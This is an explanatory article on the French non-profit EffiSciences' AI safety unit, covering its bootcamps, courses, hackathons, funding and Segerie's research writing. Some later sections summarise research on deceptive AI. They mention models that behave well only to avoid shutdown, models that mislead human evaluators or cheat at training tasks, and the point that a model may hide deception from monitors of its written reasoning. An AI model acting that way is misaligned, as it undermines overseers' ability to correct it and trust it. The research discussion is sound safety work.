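# EffiSciences' AI safety unit under Charbel-Raphaël Segerie

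## Who ran the unit and what it set out to do

EffiSciences is a French non-profit that steers students and researchers towards what it regards as the most pressing problems of the century. It began in January 2022, and by June 2023 its causes were AI safety, biological risks and climate change. AI safety means work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie led the AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024. Under him, the unit ran a ten-day residential bootcamp called ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good), taught an accredited university course called the Turing Seminar, and organised hackathons and talks. In 2024 the work moved into a new Paris organisation, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA).

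This kind of work is usually called field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people so that more of them work on a problem. The main record of the unit's field-building is its own June 2023 post, *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, which Dana, Ségerie and Berthet published on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. It reviews the first year's programmes one by one, gives advice to other field-builders and lays out a plan for the next year. The three are fairly frank, admitting that their study groups failed and that they overspent on hackathons. But they were also raising money and end the post by asking for it, so their judgements of their own success deserve more caution than their dates and head counts.

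Dana and colleagues put the EffiSciences team at about 20 volunteers and 4 employees. That count includes its work on biorisks and climate, with no separate figure for AI. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, describes EffiSciences on its grant page as a "university student group". The two descriptions are compatible if most of the volunteers were students.

### The people

Segerie (also spelled Ségerie) came to the job from machine learning. According to his CV, he studied engineering at the École Nationale des Ponts et Chaussées from 2017 to 2019. He then took the MVA (Mathematics, Vision, Learning), a machine learning master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay, in 2020–2021. ENS stands for École normale supérieure, the name of several small, selective French schools that train researchers. The one in central Paris is called ENS Ulm, after its street.

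In 2021 he was a research intern at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and at the brain-imaging centre NeuroSpin, where he worked on statistical methods for brain recordings and on brain–computer interfaces. He spent 2021–2022 as chief technology officer of a start-up, Omniscience, where he built a search engine for semi-automated literature reviews. Then he became head of the AI safety unit. Within a year or two of leaving the MVA, he was teaching his own course there.

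On his personal site, Segerie says he was a teaching assistant at two English-language programmes that teach the engineering side of AI safety, MLAB in Berkeley and ARENA in London. His experience at MLAB mattered for the unit because ML4Good took much of its technical content from that programme. Dana and colleagues call Segerie "our main teacher", and in a later funding appeal EffiSciences credits him with leading most of its AI projects since the beginning. These accounts all come from Segerie or his employer, but they are consistent and unsurprising.

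The same appeal lists Florent Berthet as director of EffiSciences and Diane Letourneur as head of the biorisk unit and teacher of a biorisk seminar at ENS Ulm. The retrospective lists Léo Dana first among its three authors, without a title. Five more people helped to write it: Siméon Campos, Quentin Didier, Jérémy Andréoletti, Anouk Hannot and Tom David. The post does not specify which of them were staff and which were volunteers.

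In his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andréoletti calls himself a co-founder of EffiSciences and describes a doctorate in computational biology at ENS. His projects for the association had little to do with AI. He worked on a report about mission-driven research, with recommendations for French research bodies, and on a seminar on the same theme. In a later profile, under the name Jeremy A, he again calls himself a co-founder and lists his new post as head of research at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a French organisation that works on AI security.

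It is less clear who founded the AI safety unit, as distinct from the association. Dana and colleagues count the work of the unit's "founders & volunteers" among its results, reasoning that the founders would not otherwise have done all of that work, but they do not name the founders. Segerie is the obvious candidate, but on his CV he claims only to have headed the unit, whereas he claims to have founded ML4Good and co-founded CeSIA.

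Several of these people came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and who often conclude that risks to humanity's survival deserve far more attention than they get. Berthet co-founded EA France, the movement's national association, before directing EffiSciences, and Andréoletti co-started an effective altruism group at ENS. The retrospective does not use the term "effective altruism" and describes the mission as mobilising scientific research. But when Dana and colleagues argue for working in France because its potential is "neglected", they are applying one of the movement's standard tests for choosing a cause, which is to ask how few people are already working on it.

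### The money

The movement also supplied funders. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, recommended a grant of $9,600 to EffiSciences for programmes that encourage students to research existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Open Philanthropy gives AI alignment, biological risks and climate change as examples, so the grant supported the association's work as a whole, not the AI unit alone. The grant was small, less than the roughly €12,000 that the unit's two introductory hackathons cost.

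EffiSciences posted a later appeal for money on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, some time between the June 2023 retrospective and the spring of 2024. It named its most recent funders as Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme of quick grants for work on existential risk, but gave no amounts. It said it had enough cash to last until the end of April 2024 and asked for up to twelve months' more funding. It planned to spend the money on writing in support of AI safety in France, research positions and internships, bootcamps abroad, and better relations between people working on AI safety and those working on AI ethics. The appeal's summary is nearly all about AI, with one sentence on biorisks and nothing on climate change, so AI safety had evidently become the main focus of an association that started with a broader one.

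### The two goals

Dana and colleagues give the unit two major goals. One was to bring talented people into AI safety by teaching them and pointing them towards openings. They argue that France has strong students, most of whom had never heard about the most dangerous risks from AI, so someone who told them could expect to find good recruits that nobody else was reaching. In its appeal for funds, EffiSciences adds that French researchers are among the best in the world in mathematics and computer science, and that France had no route into AI safety until the association began to build one. EffiSciences was asking for money and so had reason to say there was no route, but the argument requires only that such routes were scarce.

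The other goal was to win AI safety a place in French academia. AI ethics, the study of matters such as discrimination, privacy and accountability in the use of AI, already had academic approval in France. A professor could teach it without difficulty and find support for research on it. Dana and colleagues believe that the most scientifically grounded part of AI safety could gain similar approval, and that the best institutions would then allow both teaching and research in it. Students drawn to AI safety would no longer have to choose between it and an academic career, so more people would enter the field, which would serve the first goal.

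By June 2023, there was some evidence that approval could lead to teaching, since the unit had run accredited courses at three institutions. Dana and colleagues take this as proof that topics such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out in detail what computations a trained neural network performs, are mature enough for a university syllabus. They suggest that other groups with a capable teacher might get a course by sending a couple of emails.

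The step from teaching to research had much less support. A university risks little by letting an outsider teach an optional course, but a doctoral place or a permanent post costs it money for years. Dana and colleagues report in the same document that many of the top students in their seminar were looking for internships in France and could not find any in AI safety. Those students still had to choose between the field and a French academic career.

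The phrase "most scientifically grounded" also matters to the argument because a department can approve technical topics without taking a view on whether AI might escape human control. Interpretability looks like ordinary machine learning, and so does the study of how models fail when the data change, which was the subject of the unit's own hackathons. The Turing Seminar also covered the larger worry, with a presentation on the ways AI could cause harm. But a department that accepts the technical topics does not necessarily accept that worry, which was the unit's reason for wanting the topics taught.

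EffiSciences meant to draw on the standing of AI ethics, so it had good reason to avoid a quarrel with researchers in that field. Dana and colleagues treat AI ethics and AI safety as overlapping and complementary, and wanted to meet established researchers and help them turn their agendas towards safety. In the appeal, EffiSciences hopes for a healthier conversation between the two camps than it had observed in other countries. It lists a bad reputation first among the things that might make the project fail, because talented people would stay away if AI safety, or EffiSciences itself, came to be poorly regarded in France. Its remedy was to talk to people at different ends of the debate about AI.

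### The ExTRA pipeline

The unit wrote a theory of change, an explanation of how its activities were supposed to lead to safer AI. The June 2023 version, called the ExTRA pipeline, has four stages: Exposure, Technical upskilling, Research and Alignment.

Exposure means a student hears, often for the first time, why some researchers think advanced AI is dangerous and what they are doing about it. Talks, one-day trainings and introductory hackathons are forms of exposure. Dana and colleagues advise starting from what the student already finds interesting and showing how it connects to AI safety. They also advise field-builders to tell the truth and admit their uncertainties, which they expect to help in the long run.

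In technical upskilling, students learn to do the work. At ML4Good they started with the basics of PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and went on to build a transformer, the design behind today's language models, from scratch. The unit came to think that skills were at most half of the benefit. The rest was what it called kickstarting, which meant getting a person to start working on AI safety at all, and which has no letter in the acronym. Many capable students assume that they are years away from being useful, and Dana and colleagues wanted them to see that they could be doing meaningful work within two years. The unit was content with a short bootcamp because persuading someone to begin takes less time than teaching them machine learning.

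Dana and colleagues described the existing routes into AI safety research as "clogged" because there were too few internships and doctoral places, and many of the students the unit had trained could not find a first position. The unit had one research intern in June 2023 and planned to offer more internships the following year. EffiSciences also posted a notice on LessWrong asking for mentors to supervise groups of one to three students on a technical or conceptual project, for an hour or two a week over about three months. It urged people who doubted their skills or availability to apply anyway and told them that it would most likely get in touch in any case, which suggests that supervisors were in short supply.

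In the appeal, EffiSciences acknowledges the danger that, because of this shortage, people it trained might struggle to find an internship or a job. Dana and colleagues concluded from the same shortage that field-builders should concentrate on a very small number of people, since only the extremely able and motivated would get one of the few places. They thought one could usually recognise these people in advance.

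The unit's measure of success was looser than that advice. It called a person "highly engaged" if they were convinced of the problem and acting on it, whether by studying, writing blog posts, teaching a course, doing an internship or working in policy. Someone could therefore count as highly engaged while still in the second stage of the pipeline, with no prospect of a research position. The unit summarised its effect on these people in a single figure, the "counterfactual full-time equivalent", which was its estimate of how much full-time work they would do on AI safety in the coming months that they would not have done without the unit.

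The last stage, Alignment, is the vaguest. In technical writing, the word means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, but here it seems to mean the point at which research makes AI safer in practice. Dana and colleagues included promoting concrete AI governance measures among these final steps. As of June 2023, the unit had worked mostly on exposure and technical upskilling. It wanted to be more directly involved in research, but planned to leave the final steps to other organisations for the time being.

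That boundary was not strict even then. Later in the same post, in the plan for the next year, Dana and colleagues promise more resources for AI governance, training days on the subject, outreach to schools of political science, and efforts to connect safety researchers with policymakers. The two passages are consistent if the unit meant to train people for policy work and leave the lobbying to others. In the appeal, EffiSciences goes further and writes of using its position to influence French research and policy, "although with extreme care when it comes to policy". Segerie's CV now lists CeSIA's work under French, European and international headings, all three of which are about governance.

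## How the courses, bootcamps and events worked

In its first year the unit tried seven formats, some to introduce students to AI safety and others to train them. Dana and colleagues reported these attendance figures and costs in June 2023:

| Programme | Format | Times run | Attendance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | Ten-day residential bootcamp | 2 in France | 36 | About €900 a participant |
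| Turing Seminar | Ten two-hour classes, for credit | 3 | 40 | Not given |
| Training day | The seminar in a single day | 3 | 45 | About €100 for food |
| Educational hackathons | Programming contests on one safety problem | 2 | About 150 | About €12,000 |
| Apart Research hackathons | Two-day research contests | 4 | Not given | Very low; Apart paid for food |
| Student talks | Introductions to AI risk | Several | 250 | Not given |
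| Lovelace groups | Self-study groups of five | 4 groups | 20 | Not given |

### ML4Good

For each camp, the unit rented a rural lodge, where two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees spent ten days. At first the trainees coded for about seven hours a day. They began with PyTorch, worked up to a transformer, and learned the basics of interpretability and of reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding it for good results. In the evenings they heard summaries of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that many AI safety groups use, along with talks on the research literature and presentations by machine learning researchers. Towards the end they coded less, read more and worked on small projects.

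The exercises in ML4Good's *ML4G 2.0*, a later version of the teaching material, give a better idea of the coding. Some cover plain machine learning, such as optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. Others are closer to safety research and cover induction heads (the parts of a transformer that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text) and Grad-CAM (a method for highlighting the areas of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer). In another, trainees attack an image classifier by altering a patch of the picture. Several exercises come in a normal and a hard version, presumably because ML4Good took beginners but hoped to interest advanced students too.

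MLAB, the Berkeley bootcamp behind much of this material, was a harder course for people who could already program well. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, ran it in January and August 2022 and then had no plans to run it again. In its invitation to the August camp, *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment*, Redwood told applicants to expect about eight hours of pair programming a day, five or six days a week, plus lectures and readings. Applicants needed about a year of university mathematics and had to take online tests. Redwood paid for travel, housing and food. The January round had 28 participants, and Redwood hired three of them and three of the teaching assistants.

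EffiSciences had almost no research jobs to offer, so it had less reason to train people until they were ready to work as engineers. The camp could last only ten days because its main aim was to get participants started, and Dana and colleagues expected study groups and hackathons to continue the technical training afterwards. The short camp was also much cheaper than MLAB. At €900 per person, a camp of 18 people would cost about €16,000. The follow-up was the weak point, because the study groups that the unit set up in November 2022, mostly for people who had been to ML4Good, did not last long.

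Dana and colleagues judged ML4Good their best programme, and by their count 16 of the 36 participants became highly engaged. They warned other organisers that each ten-day camp takes a lot of work to prepare and run. They also found the camp useful for people heading into governance, who came away with some understanding of how AI systems work inside. They advised teaching in English and accepting candidates from abroad, because the international applicants for the next round had impressed them.

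### The Turing Seminar and the one-day version

The Turing Seminar consisted of ten two-hour sessions, for which Segerie made about a thousand slides. He began with what the best AI systems could do, then covered how AI might cause serious harm, and ended with the interpretability of image-recognition networks and transformers. Much of the syllabus came from AGI Safety Fundamentals. Dana and colleagues found that even an academic course had to be very interactive, so they recommend ten-minute student discussions in some sessions and exercises after each part of a lesson. The unit also worked with other researchers to set a final exam on AI safety in those researchers' courses.

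The unit taught the seminar in the MVA, at ENS Paris-Saclay and at ENS Ulm. Dana and colleagues count these as three top universities, although the MVA is a programme at ENS Paris-Saclay. Classes averaged about 13 students. Of the 40 students in total, five wanted to learn more and two were going to teach the course the following year.

Dana and colleagues concede that this was not an efficient way to recruit people, and attribute this partly to the lack of AI safety internships in France. That is plausible, but another, simpler reason is probably that students can take an accredited course out of curiosity or for the credit, whereas someone who gives up ten days for a bootcamp has usually decided that the subject matters.

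Dana and colleagues valued the seminar mainly because it gave the unit credibility with the universities, which they expected to lead to more collaboration. Teaching at ENS Ulm continued after the unit ended, and in the programme for a later event CeSIA describes itself as giving accredited courses there. It is less clear whether the seminar led to any other collaborations, since Dana and colleagues name none.

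The training day was a less technical version of the seminar. Students heard talks on why AI safety might be an important problem, with examples of technical problems and proposed solutions, and did exercises between talks. The unit gave the talks in French and put the slides and recordings online. The only expense was food, apart from the work of preparing the talks and workshops.

Dana and colleagues liked the format because it was inexpensive and a good filter for ML4Good. Someone who wants more after a day of dense talks is a promising candidate for a ten-day camp, and the unit risks very little to find that out. After three runs with 45 students, they were still only "optimistic" about how much people learned, but they planned to hold the days regularly. The later CeSIA event had a similar outline but was even shorter, with half an hour on the risks of AI, half an hour on solutions,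 and fifteen minutes on governance.

### Hackathons and talks

The unit organised its first hackathon in October 2022 with 42 AI, an association at the Paris programming school 42. About 150 students came, and the speakers were the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong. A second hackathon on the same topic ran remotely for two months, in connection with the Collège de France, and some students did it as coursework. Dana and colleagues give 150 as the attendance both for the October event and for the two events together, so the number of people who took part in the second is unclear.

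The topic was robustness to distribution shift, which means getting a model to work on data that differ from its training data. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), the task description for the remote event, gives the example of a hospital that trains a classifier to recognise pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from X-rays. Many patients with the condition are already being treated with a chest drain, which appears on the image as an easily recognisable straight line. The classifier can get the right answers in training by detecting the drain, but it is then useless for untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

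"Has a collapsed lung" and "has a chest drain" fit the training data about equally well, so the data give the model no basis for picking the one its developers meant. This matters for AI safety because a system may similarly learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and departs from it only in a new situation, a problem called goal misgeneralisation.

*New Hackathon*, EffiSciences' announcement of the remote event, barred contestants from labelling images by hand or using other datasets. They could start from an existing model only if it had been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. One reader asked whether picking out the parts of such a model that respond to faces and not to text would count as hand-labelling. Doing so would remove the ambiguity that the contest was about, because a person would have chosen the right feature for the model.

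Dana and colleagues thought the two hackathons had taken too much time and money for what they achieved, with three of about 150 people highly engaged. If they did it again, they would hold a "thinkathon", where students would discuss the risks of AI in depth instead of spending their time on PyTorch. This makes sense, since a student could do well in this contest by treating it as an ordinary image-classification problem and never think about AI risk. They did see one lasting benefit, as many people and institutions in France first heard of EffiSciences through these events.

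The four hackathons that the unit hosted for Apart Research went better, and they cost far less because EffiSciences only had to book a university room. Apart organises short AI safety research contests in many places at once. ML Safety Report's *Robustness & Evolution* listed Paris, Oxford, Stanford and Tel Aviv among the ten sites for the hackathon on mechanistic interpretability. The other three hackathons covered interpretability more broadly, verification and governance.

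These contests suited students who already knew about AI risk and had some technical training, because they could try research for two days without first finding a supervisor. EffiSciences teams came first and fourth in the interpretability contest and second in the governance one. By June 2023, however, none of the teams had finished and published its proposal. The students still needed time and guidance to complete the research they had started.

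The talks reached more students than any other format. The unit adapted Shah's introductory talks for people new to machine learning and described some existing research to show them what the field was like. It also hosted a question-and-answer session with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Of the 250 students who came to the talks, about ten were still in contact with the unit in June 2023.

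Dana and colleagues blame the absence of a "fast feedback loop" and conclude that one-to-one contact seems necessary. A speaker addressing a full room has little chance to learn what each listener doubts or might want to do next. The unit held separate talks for researchers with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, and David Dalrymple, known as Davidad. Dana and colleagues say these drew senior academics and made collaborations possible, but give no examples. They still recommend talks to help a new group get known at a school before organising something bigger there.

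### The Lovelace groups and the Friday meetings

In November 2022 the unit's Lovelace program put 20 students into four groups of five to work on AI safety projects. The members of each group were supposed to meet weekly and hold one another accountable so that they would need less mentoring, which was attractive because mentors were scarce.

The arrangement did not work. Groups that met remotely interacted less, had trouble finding a time, and soon stopped meeting. Some students lost momentum once they were on their own and gave up, citing a lack of time or motivation. The groups could ask the unit for advice but did not, perhaps because students who had fallen behind were reluctant to tell the organisers.

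Dana and colleagues would now give such groups a minimum to do or read each week, encourage weekly meetings and provide mentoring at least every three weeks. In its *Application to become an AI Safety Project Mentor*, EffiSciences sought mentors who would meet their students every week.

In spring 2023 the unit began holding the Frid'AIs, weekly in-person meetings at ENS Ulm. Each Friday someone gave a talk, the group discussed it, and then people stayed to work side by side. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15 in two months. Nobody had to arrange a time, and students who had made no progress that week could still come and hear the talk.

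Dana and colleagues take this as a sign that meeting in person works, which may be right. But the Friday meetings also required much less of people, since a Frid'AI succeeded if they turned up, while a Lovelace group failed if its members did not work on a project. The figure of 15 shows that students liked coming, but it does not measure how much work they did.

### ML4Good after EffiSciences

Almost from the start, the unit helped other groups copy ML4Good by offering them its programme, notebooks, teachers and advice on logistics. The Lausanne AI Alignment group, which grew out of the first French camp, held a camp in Switzerland in February 2023 and planned another for that September. In Germany, Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner prepared a camp for late August. According to ML4Good's *Apply to ML4G Germany* (2023), trainees would spend seven days on deep learning, including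 building the image-recognition network ResNet from scratch, and three days on safety literature and projects. The organisers wanted some coding experience but told applicants that motivation mattered more.

ML4Good (2024) again advertised ten-day camps for the summer of 2024, this time in the UK and Germany. The camps had grown, and a participant at the German one counted 25 trainees, five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook (*ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, 2024).

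Open Philanthropy paid for much of this growth. At first it supported a separate host in each country. It recommended €53,000 for the German camp in May 2024, according to *Effective Altruism Germany* (2024), a grant record from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving. It also recommended £82,300 to Dandelion Labs for two British camps. By January 2025 Open Philanthropy was supporting ML4Good directly, with a grant of £114,504 recorded in its *ML4Good* (2025). Good Ventures lists a later grant of £709,496 over two years.

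The fullest account of the new organisation is Gergő Gaspar's interview, shortly before July 2025, with Carolina Oliveira, then one of its two full-time staff. ML4Good was running 12 camps that year. A typical camp drew 130 to 150 applications. The staff interviewed about 40 applicants and chose about 20.

ML4Good had recently added interviews because it had previously relied on a written form, and applicants had begun using language models to write their answers, which made motivation easy to fake. Each interview took about 15 minutes and was mostly about the candidate's motives and plans, which Oliveira considered more important than technical background.

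Oliveira put the average budget at €30,000 a camp. The cheapest had cost about €22,000, for 20 people over eight days, and the most expensive about €40,000, for 26 people. That is about €1,100 to €1,540 a participant, well above the €900 that the unit reported in 2023. Oliveira thought the early camps had probably cost more, because the organisers planned them one at a time without established routines, but the unit's own figure suggests they cost less.

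Staff pay may explain the difference. By 2025 the largest expense was staff, including teachers, teaching assistants and a chef, whereas EffiSciences had relied heavily on volunteers. Dana and colleagues do not itemize their figure, so it is unclear whether it included the teachers' time. Oliveira would not disclose the yearly budget, but 12 camps at the average price come to about €360,000. The two-year grant from Open Philanthropy would cover most or all of that.

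Oliveira believed that ML4Good's first camps were mainly for students, though she had not been there at the time. By 2025 the organisation was also looking for people with work experience. Its board expected advanced AI to arrive sooner than it had previously thought, and wanted participants who could contribute without going through several fellowships first. Professionals were also easier to place in jobs, since they could apply for posts that a recent graduate would not get. Recruiting them was a sensible response to the shortage of first positions that had held back the unit's students.

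Participants did 10 to 20 hours of preparation before a camp, but ML4Good offered little afterwards beyond occasional meetups and updates. It had kept the unit's short format but had not adopted the study groups that were supposed to follow it. Oliveira said that finding motivated people outside the existing AI safety community was a major difficulty, and that it grew with the number of camps.

The first governance camp ran for ten days in July 2025, in France, with Segerie as an instructor. According to ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (2025), the organisation had already held camps in Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy. Applicants needed no technical knowledge, although about 40% of the planned curriculum came from the technical camp. The rest was to include the history of measures such as the EU's AI Act, approaches to governance around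 the world, and workshops on explaining AI risk to lawmakers and the public. The camp took up an idea from two years earlier, when Dana and colleagues had wanted to make governance versions of the unit's technical programmes.

In 2026 ML4Good offered both technical and governance camps, each lasting eight days and taking about 20 people. For the spring, it announced four technical camps, in Western Europe, Central Europe, South Africa and Canada, and two governance camps, in South Africa and Europe. ML4Good (2026) scheduled a second round for September and October, with two technical camps, in the UK and France, and two governance and strategy camps, both in France. The ten camps had places for about 200 people, compared with the 36 who attended the unit's first two camps. Teaching, food and lodging were free, but participants normally paid for their own travel.

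For the September and October camps, ML4Good looked for people who had taken a first step into AI safety, such as finishing an introductory course or reading widely. ML4Good (2026) told applicants that the form would take 30 to 45 minutes and that the organisation would reject AI-written applications. For its 2027 camps, ML4Good sought teachers with expertise in biosecurity as well as AI safety, and planned a bootcamp for people who want to found organisations.

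## Research, public writing and the move to CeSIA

By June 2023 the unit had produced almost no research of its own. Dana and colleagues reported one intern, three hackathon prizes and no finished publications. The research from the EffiSciences years consists mostly of student projects and Segerie's writing, much of it about the weaknesses of other people's safety methods.

### The November 2023 hackathon

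The largest batch of student work came from the Turing Seminar. On 11 and 12 November 2023, EffiSciences ended the course with a hackathon in which 44 participants submitted 28 projects. Most summarised a debate or a body of literature, on subjects such as open-source models, the EU's AI Act and DeepMind's alignment plan. Two students instead analysed 1,644 publications on AI safety from the previous five years and found that more than 80% dated from 2023. EffiSciences thought some of the projects could become valuable blog posts.

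A few students ran experiments on neural networks. David Heurtel-Depeiges tried to make an image-recognition network easier to interpret. Such networks consist of neurons, simple units that each output a number for a given image. A neuron is easier to interpret if it detects only one thing, such as a wheel or a dog's ear, but many respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

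Dictionary learning is a way of finding better units. The researcher records the neurons' outputs on many images, then searches those outputs for a large set of patterns, called features. Each feature is a particular combination of neurons, and adding a few features together should roughly reproduce the outputs for any one image.

Heurtel-Depeiges examined 100 random features and found 46 of them interpretable and monosemantic, meaning they responded to one recognisable thing. Only 2 of 100 random neurons met that standard. The gap is too wide to be luck, but the verdicts depend on someone's judgement of what a set of images has in common. One reader looked at the images for a feature labelled as pointy, metallic objects and thought it responded to an array of such objects packed together. A good check on the 46 would be the reader's suggestion to give the written label to a model that can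 process images, ask it to pick matching pictures from a random sample, and compare its picks with the pictures that activate the feature.

### The survey of RLHF

In January 2023, Segerie published *Compendium of problems with RLHF* on LessWrong, where he posts under his first name, Charbel-Raphaël. It was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the main method for making language models behave as their developers want. In July, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) published a much larger survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Segerie was one of its 32 authors. According to their announcement, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, they surveyed over 250 papers.

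RLHF has three steps. People indicate which of a model's outputs they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, often with a penalty for behaving too differently from before.

Casper and colleagues describe what can go wrong at each step of RLHF and separate problems that a better version could fix from those that need another method. In one experiment they cite, people judged a robot hand from two-dimensional pictures while it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because in the pictures this looked like grasping. Casper and colleagues count this kind of problem as fixable, presumably because the developers could show people more.

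Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem that people cannot reliably judge work that is too hard for them. In one study they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries that a model had written. More feedback of the same quality would not help much. Because the reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good, a model can also score well by misleading them. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers should use several overlapping safety measures and disclose more about how they use RLHF.

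It is hard to tell how much of this was Segerie's work. He is the thirteenth author, with EffiSciences as his affiliation. One of his co-authors wrote that the team paid attention to his compendium when designing the survey, so he probably had some influence on the survey's outline. On his CV, Segerie shortens the author list to "Casper, Segerie et al.", which makes his part look bigger than it was. The paper is the only journal article on AI safety that he lists from his time at the unit.

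### The case against interpretability

Segerie's best-known work from the period is *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long post published in August 2023. A theory of impact is an account of how a line of research would reduce risk. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, had listed 20 for interpretability, and Segerie rejected most of them. He wrote that he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong so that readers would disagree with him on precise points.

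Segerie's main argument was that for almost any goal interpretability might serve, some other method serves it better. The goal he took most seriously was detecting deception, in which a model behaves well only because it expects its developers to correct it or shut it down if it doesn't. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, it would most likely have done so by ordinary prompting. He also expected the first dangerous systems to write out much of their reasoning in English, which people can monitor more easily than neurons.

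There might also be nothing inside the model to find. Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who had pointed out that a factory cleaning robot need not have a plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have a plan to do so, but it might still take the chance if one came.

Segerie was just as sceptical of "enumerative safety", the idea of listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that detects weapons, so the feature alone does not show whether the model is dangerous. This problem would remain even if all 100 of Heurtel-Depeiges's features had been interpretable.

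Segerie added that interpretability could do harm, by giving developers a false sense of control or by helping them build more capable systems, and that too many of the field's newcomers were working on it. At ARENA, the London training programme, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. The same thing happened at ML4Good, and Segerie blamed himself: "I have redirected too many people to it." A footnote to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* says that he strongly encouraged contestants at his own two hackathons to use interpretability, but none of them did.

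Two months earlier, he and his co-authors had cited interpretability as proof that AI safety was mature enough for a university course. The two positions are compatible, since a subject can be mature enough to teach without being the best way to reduce risk. Segerie thought the best argument for interpretability was outreach, because students liked it. He later admitted that he scheduled it early in his seminar to catch their attention.

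As alternatives, he recommended doing technical work to support regulation, testing for dangerous capabilities, and explaining the risks to the public. He wanted to slow AI development by spreading a "safety culture", and to wait a couple of decades before reconsidering.

### Replies and second thoughts

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that this is the wrong way to judge basic science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and he considered interpretability the best hope for understanding how neural networks work. Segerie replied that one could defend any research programme that way. That reply seems fair, but Ngo made a better point later in the exchange when he said that Segerie had listed his alternatives without really arguing for them. Segerie conceded this for governance and said he hoped to make the case in another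 post.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described interpretability as a bet on creating new tools, whose uses would become clear as they improved. He also pointed out that Segerie's objections applied to other alignment work, since most techniques for building aligned models could also help people build more capable ones, and a model might learn to get around most of these techniques. Shah suggested that the honest title would have been "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". This is probably the most damaging reply, and Segerie more or less accepted it. In the discussion under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he replied that he did think most alignment work mattered less than governance, and that he had picked interpretability as a narrow target to practise his writing on.

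Hubinger expected other methods to be even harder than detecting deception, so he did not think its difficulty was a reason to prefer them. He was particularly doubtful about monitoring written reasoning, since a model need not write its deception down legibly. An ARENA organiser objected to Segerie's use of its final projects as evidence, because the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork.

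Others agreed with part of the post. Ryan Greenblatt thought that attempts to explain networks from their smallest parts up would be useful only if they achieved very ambitious goals, and that they were nowhere near doing so. He saw a clearer use for methods that start from a model's overall behaviour. Abram Demski, who was considering interpretability work himself, thought much of the argument was that existing work was unimpressive, which people could answer by doing better work. He still wished that everyone entering the field would read the post.

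Two of Segerie's students, Gabriel Ben Zenou and Joachim Collin, used the November hackathon to summarise the debate and criticise his position. He replied in comments on their document and included the project in the public selection.

A later essay, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, accepts that a neural network could in principle hide deception from any tool. But it argues that training produces only certain kinds of network, which may be much easier to inspect than the worst case. Deception is also a high-level behaviour, so researchers might be able to detect it without understanding every neuron, much as engineers can test a bridge without tracking the crystals in its materials. The essay presents this as a plausible story rather than a prediction. That is enough to answer the claim that interpretability cannot work, but not the claim that other work deserves the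 funding more.

After co-founding CeSIA, Segerie reviewed the post and graded its claims one by one. He said he had been "too confident" that nobody could list a model's features, since sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning, had worked much better than he expected. He thought he had been basically wrong that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish. He also softened his claim that auditing a model for deception with interpretability was out of reach, and now said only that doing it without interpretability was much simpler.

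He kept his view of priorities. The sparse autoencoders he had seen captured only about 65% of the variation in a model's activity, and he doubted that they would reveal a hidden behaviour if their training data never triggered it. He still could not name an interpretability technique that clearly beat simpler methods on a realistic task, although he mentioned that one company claimed to have one.

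By 2025 some readers thought the post was out of date. One pointed to work at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat at its training tasks. The model showed no misalignment on the researchers' main behavioural test, yet a feature they associated with a "toxic persona" was more active than in the normal model. Interpretability had picked up something the main test missed, which Segerie had doubted it could do, though this does not amount to catching a deceptive model.

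Some researchers have since proposed judging interpretability by whether it helps with practical safety tasks, a standard close to the one Segerie had wanted. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises that shift. One complaint in the surrounding discussion is that researchers will keep methods because they beat simple alternatives, whether or not they help anyone understand a model.

### The overview of AI risks

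In mid-2023 the unit also wrote *An overview of AI risks*, a public introduction for people who might work on the safety, reliability or ethics of AI. It sorted the risks into three categories, according to who would be responsible:

- **Malicious use** covers people who set out to do harm, for example with cyberattacks, engineered pathogens or mass surveillance. The unit put weaknesses that attackers can exploit here too, such as poisoned training data.
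- **Accidents and loss of control** covers developers who mean well but whose systems pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an AI system could learn to run to the end instead of learning to collect the coin.
- **Systemic issues** covers harm that can build up even when each developer is careful. The examples include bias, mass unemployment, and people handing over so many decisions that they can no longer govern themselves.

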